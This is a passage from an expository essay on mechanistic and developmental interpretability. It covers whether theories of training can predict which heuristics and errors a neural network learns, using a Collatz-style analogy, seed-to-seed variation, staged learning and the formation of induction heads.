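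The equation from Wurgaft and colleagues still gives the best predictions of shares and timing, but it covers only two strategies, and a language model has thousands of heuristic neurons.

Predicting a particular network's errors is harder still, and even Nikankin and colleagues' list of heuristics doesn't do it well. An account of training might at least predict the kind of error. In eight of the eleven puzzle families that Todd and colleagues used for training, reversing the first two letters never changes the answer, so reversed copying always works. In the other three, which describe ways of turning and flipping a shape, reversed copying sometimes fails. A network that learned from mostly reversible puzzles might also use reversed copying where it doesn't work, much as UMA's simulated students apply a fraction procedure to the wrong operation.

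Inspection partly confirmed this. More than 97% of the time, the main copying head promoted whichever letter it was attending to, even when that letter was wrong. When the researchers inserted a false copy of a fact into the prompt, the head raised the scores of both the true and the false answers. But other heads also affect the network's choice, so we can't predict from this head alone which questions the network will get wrong.

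### Why a short rule may need a long run

A procedure can determine a result without making it easy to predict. For example, one procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, 111 steps from 27, and 18 steps from 28. The procedure is simple, but nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the number of steps, so you have to carry it out and count them.

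A neural network's training may be similar. The code, the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples determine the trained network, but the only known way to get the exact result is to carry out the training. Doing so produces the network without predicting it, and the researcher still has to find out what the network has learned.

Rough predictions may still be possible. In the number puzzle, an odd step is followed by about two halvings on average, so every three steps multiply the number by roughly three quarters. At that rate, numbers near 27 should take about 34 steps. This estimate is reasonable for numbers of that size in general but badly wrong for 27 itself.

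Physics offers a more successful example, since we can describe a gas by its temperature and a few other quantities without following its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a comparable description exists for brains. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have no lasting memory, while each brain cell may be different and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. The same doubt applies to heuristic neurons. It isn't decisive, because Wurgaft and colleagues found a single number that predicts the balance between two strategies. But asking whether a network will get 226 − 68 wrong may be more like asking about 27 than about the average.

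Researchers can also run a smaller version of the training first. Zhao and colleagues found the same order of learning in networks of different sizes, which suggests that a small network can sometimes stand in for a large one. This is a practical way to predict general patterns, but it requires studying the small network as well as the training recipe.

### When the same training gives different networks

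Two networks can have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If such networks always learned the same heuristics, researchers could ignore the starting weights. Olah calls such repetition across networks "universality" and imagines that its strongest form would allow a kind of periodic table of features. Researchers could then use one list for many networks, and an account of training would explain why the list contains those features.

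Saphra describes how she and her colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The finished networks fell into distinct clusters that generalised to new text in different ways.

To explain the clusters, the researchers used a loss surface, a landscape in which each possible set of weights is a location, the network's error is the height, and training moves downhill. They suspected that different runs had ended in different valleys, but one cluster could also have been an earlier stage of the other, in which case more training would have removed the difference. In the checkpoints, networks near the centre of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, while some other networks moved to the better cluster. The differences were therefore partly lasting and partly due to how fast the networks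 learned.

Todd and colleagues found more regularity. Their networks went through the same sequence of stages across random seeds and several designs. They learned the punctuation first, then which letters belong together, then copying, and later the zero method and elimination. These stages appeared as similar drops and plateaus in the training error.

This is good evidence that a task can fix the order of learning, but weaker evidence that the finished networks work in the same way. The researchers traced the mechanisms in detail in only one network. Their own comparison of designs also shows that similar stages can lead to different abilities:

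| Network | Correct on the general test, where copying is impossible | Correct on questions that need chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| 8 layers | 99.4% | 51.6% |
| 10 layers | 98.8% | 75.0% |

The first two networks look identical on the general test, but one is much better at chaining. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 34-point gap. With 128 questions per network, the number the researchers used to track skills during training, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 11 points. The networks differ in depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, but depth doesn't explain the scores in any simple way, because the ten-layer network scored between the other two.

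A generative explanation can accommodate variation across a population of networks. An account of training could predict that 70% of runs end in one cluster and 30% in the other, just as UMA predicts several profiles among simulated students who share the same textbooks. But a company usually releases one network, and its users need to know which cluster it belongs to.

### Predicting first and checking afterwards

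Researchers can combine the two approaches. They can use an account of training to work out which heuristics to expect and where those heuristics would give different answers, and then inspect the individual network.

In an invented example, a theory of training predicts that 70% of training runs produce networks that carry reliably in addition, and 30% produce networks that use a shortcut that fails when every column needs a carry, as in 467 + 533. Networks that carry reliably get 95% of these problems right, and networks that use the shortcut get 10%. If a new network answers one such problem wrongly, the probability that it uses the shortcut rises from 30% to 89%. A second wrong answer raises it above 99%, provided the errors are independent. Without the theory, researchers would not know which of the million possible sums of two numbers below 1,000 to test.

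The test is quick because it compares only two possibilities. A network that had learned a third method might pass it and fail elsewhere, so researchers would still need to look for neurons or attention heads that the theory doesn't explain. Their findings would improve the theory. Olah hopes to chart which circuits depend on which others, how much of the network's capacity each takes up and how much each reduces the error. He suggests that such a chart might explain how networks learn, but researchers have to identify the circuits first.

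Research that follows the formation of these circuits is called developmental interpretability. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares studying finished networks to an autopsy, and argues that studying training could let researchers notice early signs of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it develops. Researchers don't need to replace the list of heuristics to gain this advantage, since they can inspect a network at every checkpoint as well as at the end.

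The best-known finding in this field concerns induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ann Lee" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the network predict "Lee" after the next "Ann". Kendiukhov reports an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the amount by which earlier text improved predictions rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of information, and a gain of 0.4 nats means the network gives the right next token about 1.5 times as much probability. Olah says the change made a visible bump in every training curve he had seen from networks deep enough to form these heads.

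Researchers discovered this pattern by examining trained networks, but they can now reasonably expect induction heads to form in the next network and predict roughly when. The same is true of another finding Kendiukhov reviews, about how networks learn facts. Networks quickly build a rough circuit for a new fact and then refine it, and they do so more efficiently if the fact is related to something they already know. Neither pattern lets researchers predict which sums or facts a particular network will get wrong.

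Researchers have tested predictions on new cases mainly in small networks. Two examples are Wurgaft and colleagues' equation and the change to the training data that Aaditya Singh and colleagues used to make copying last. Both successes concern the balance between strategies that the researchers had already identified. Neither group predicted a new heuristic before anyone had seen it, or predicted the errors of a large language model.
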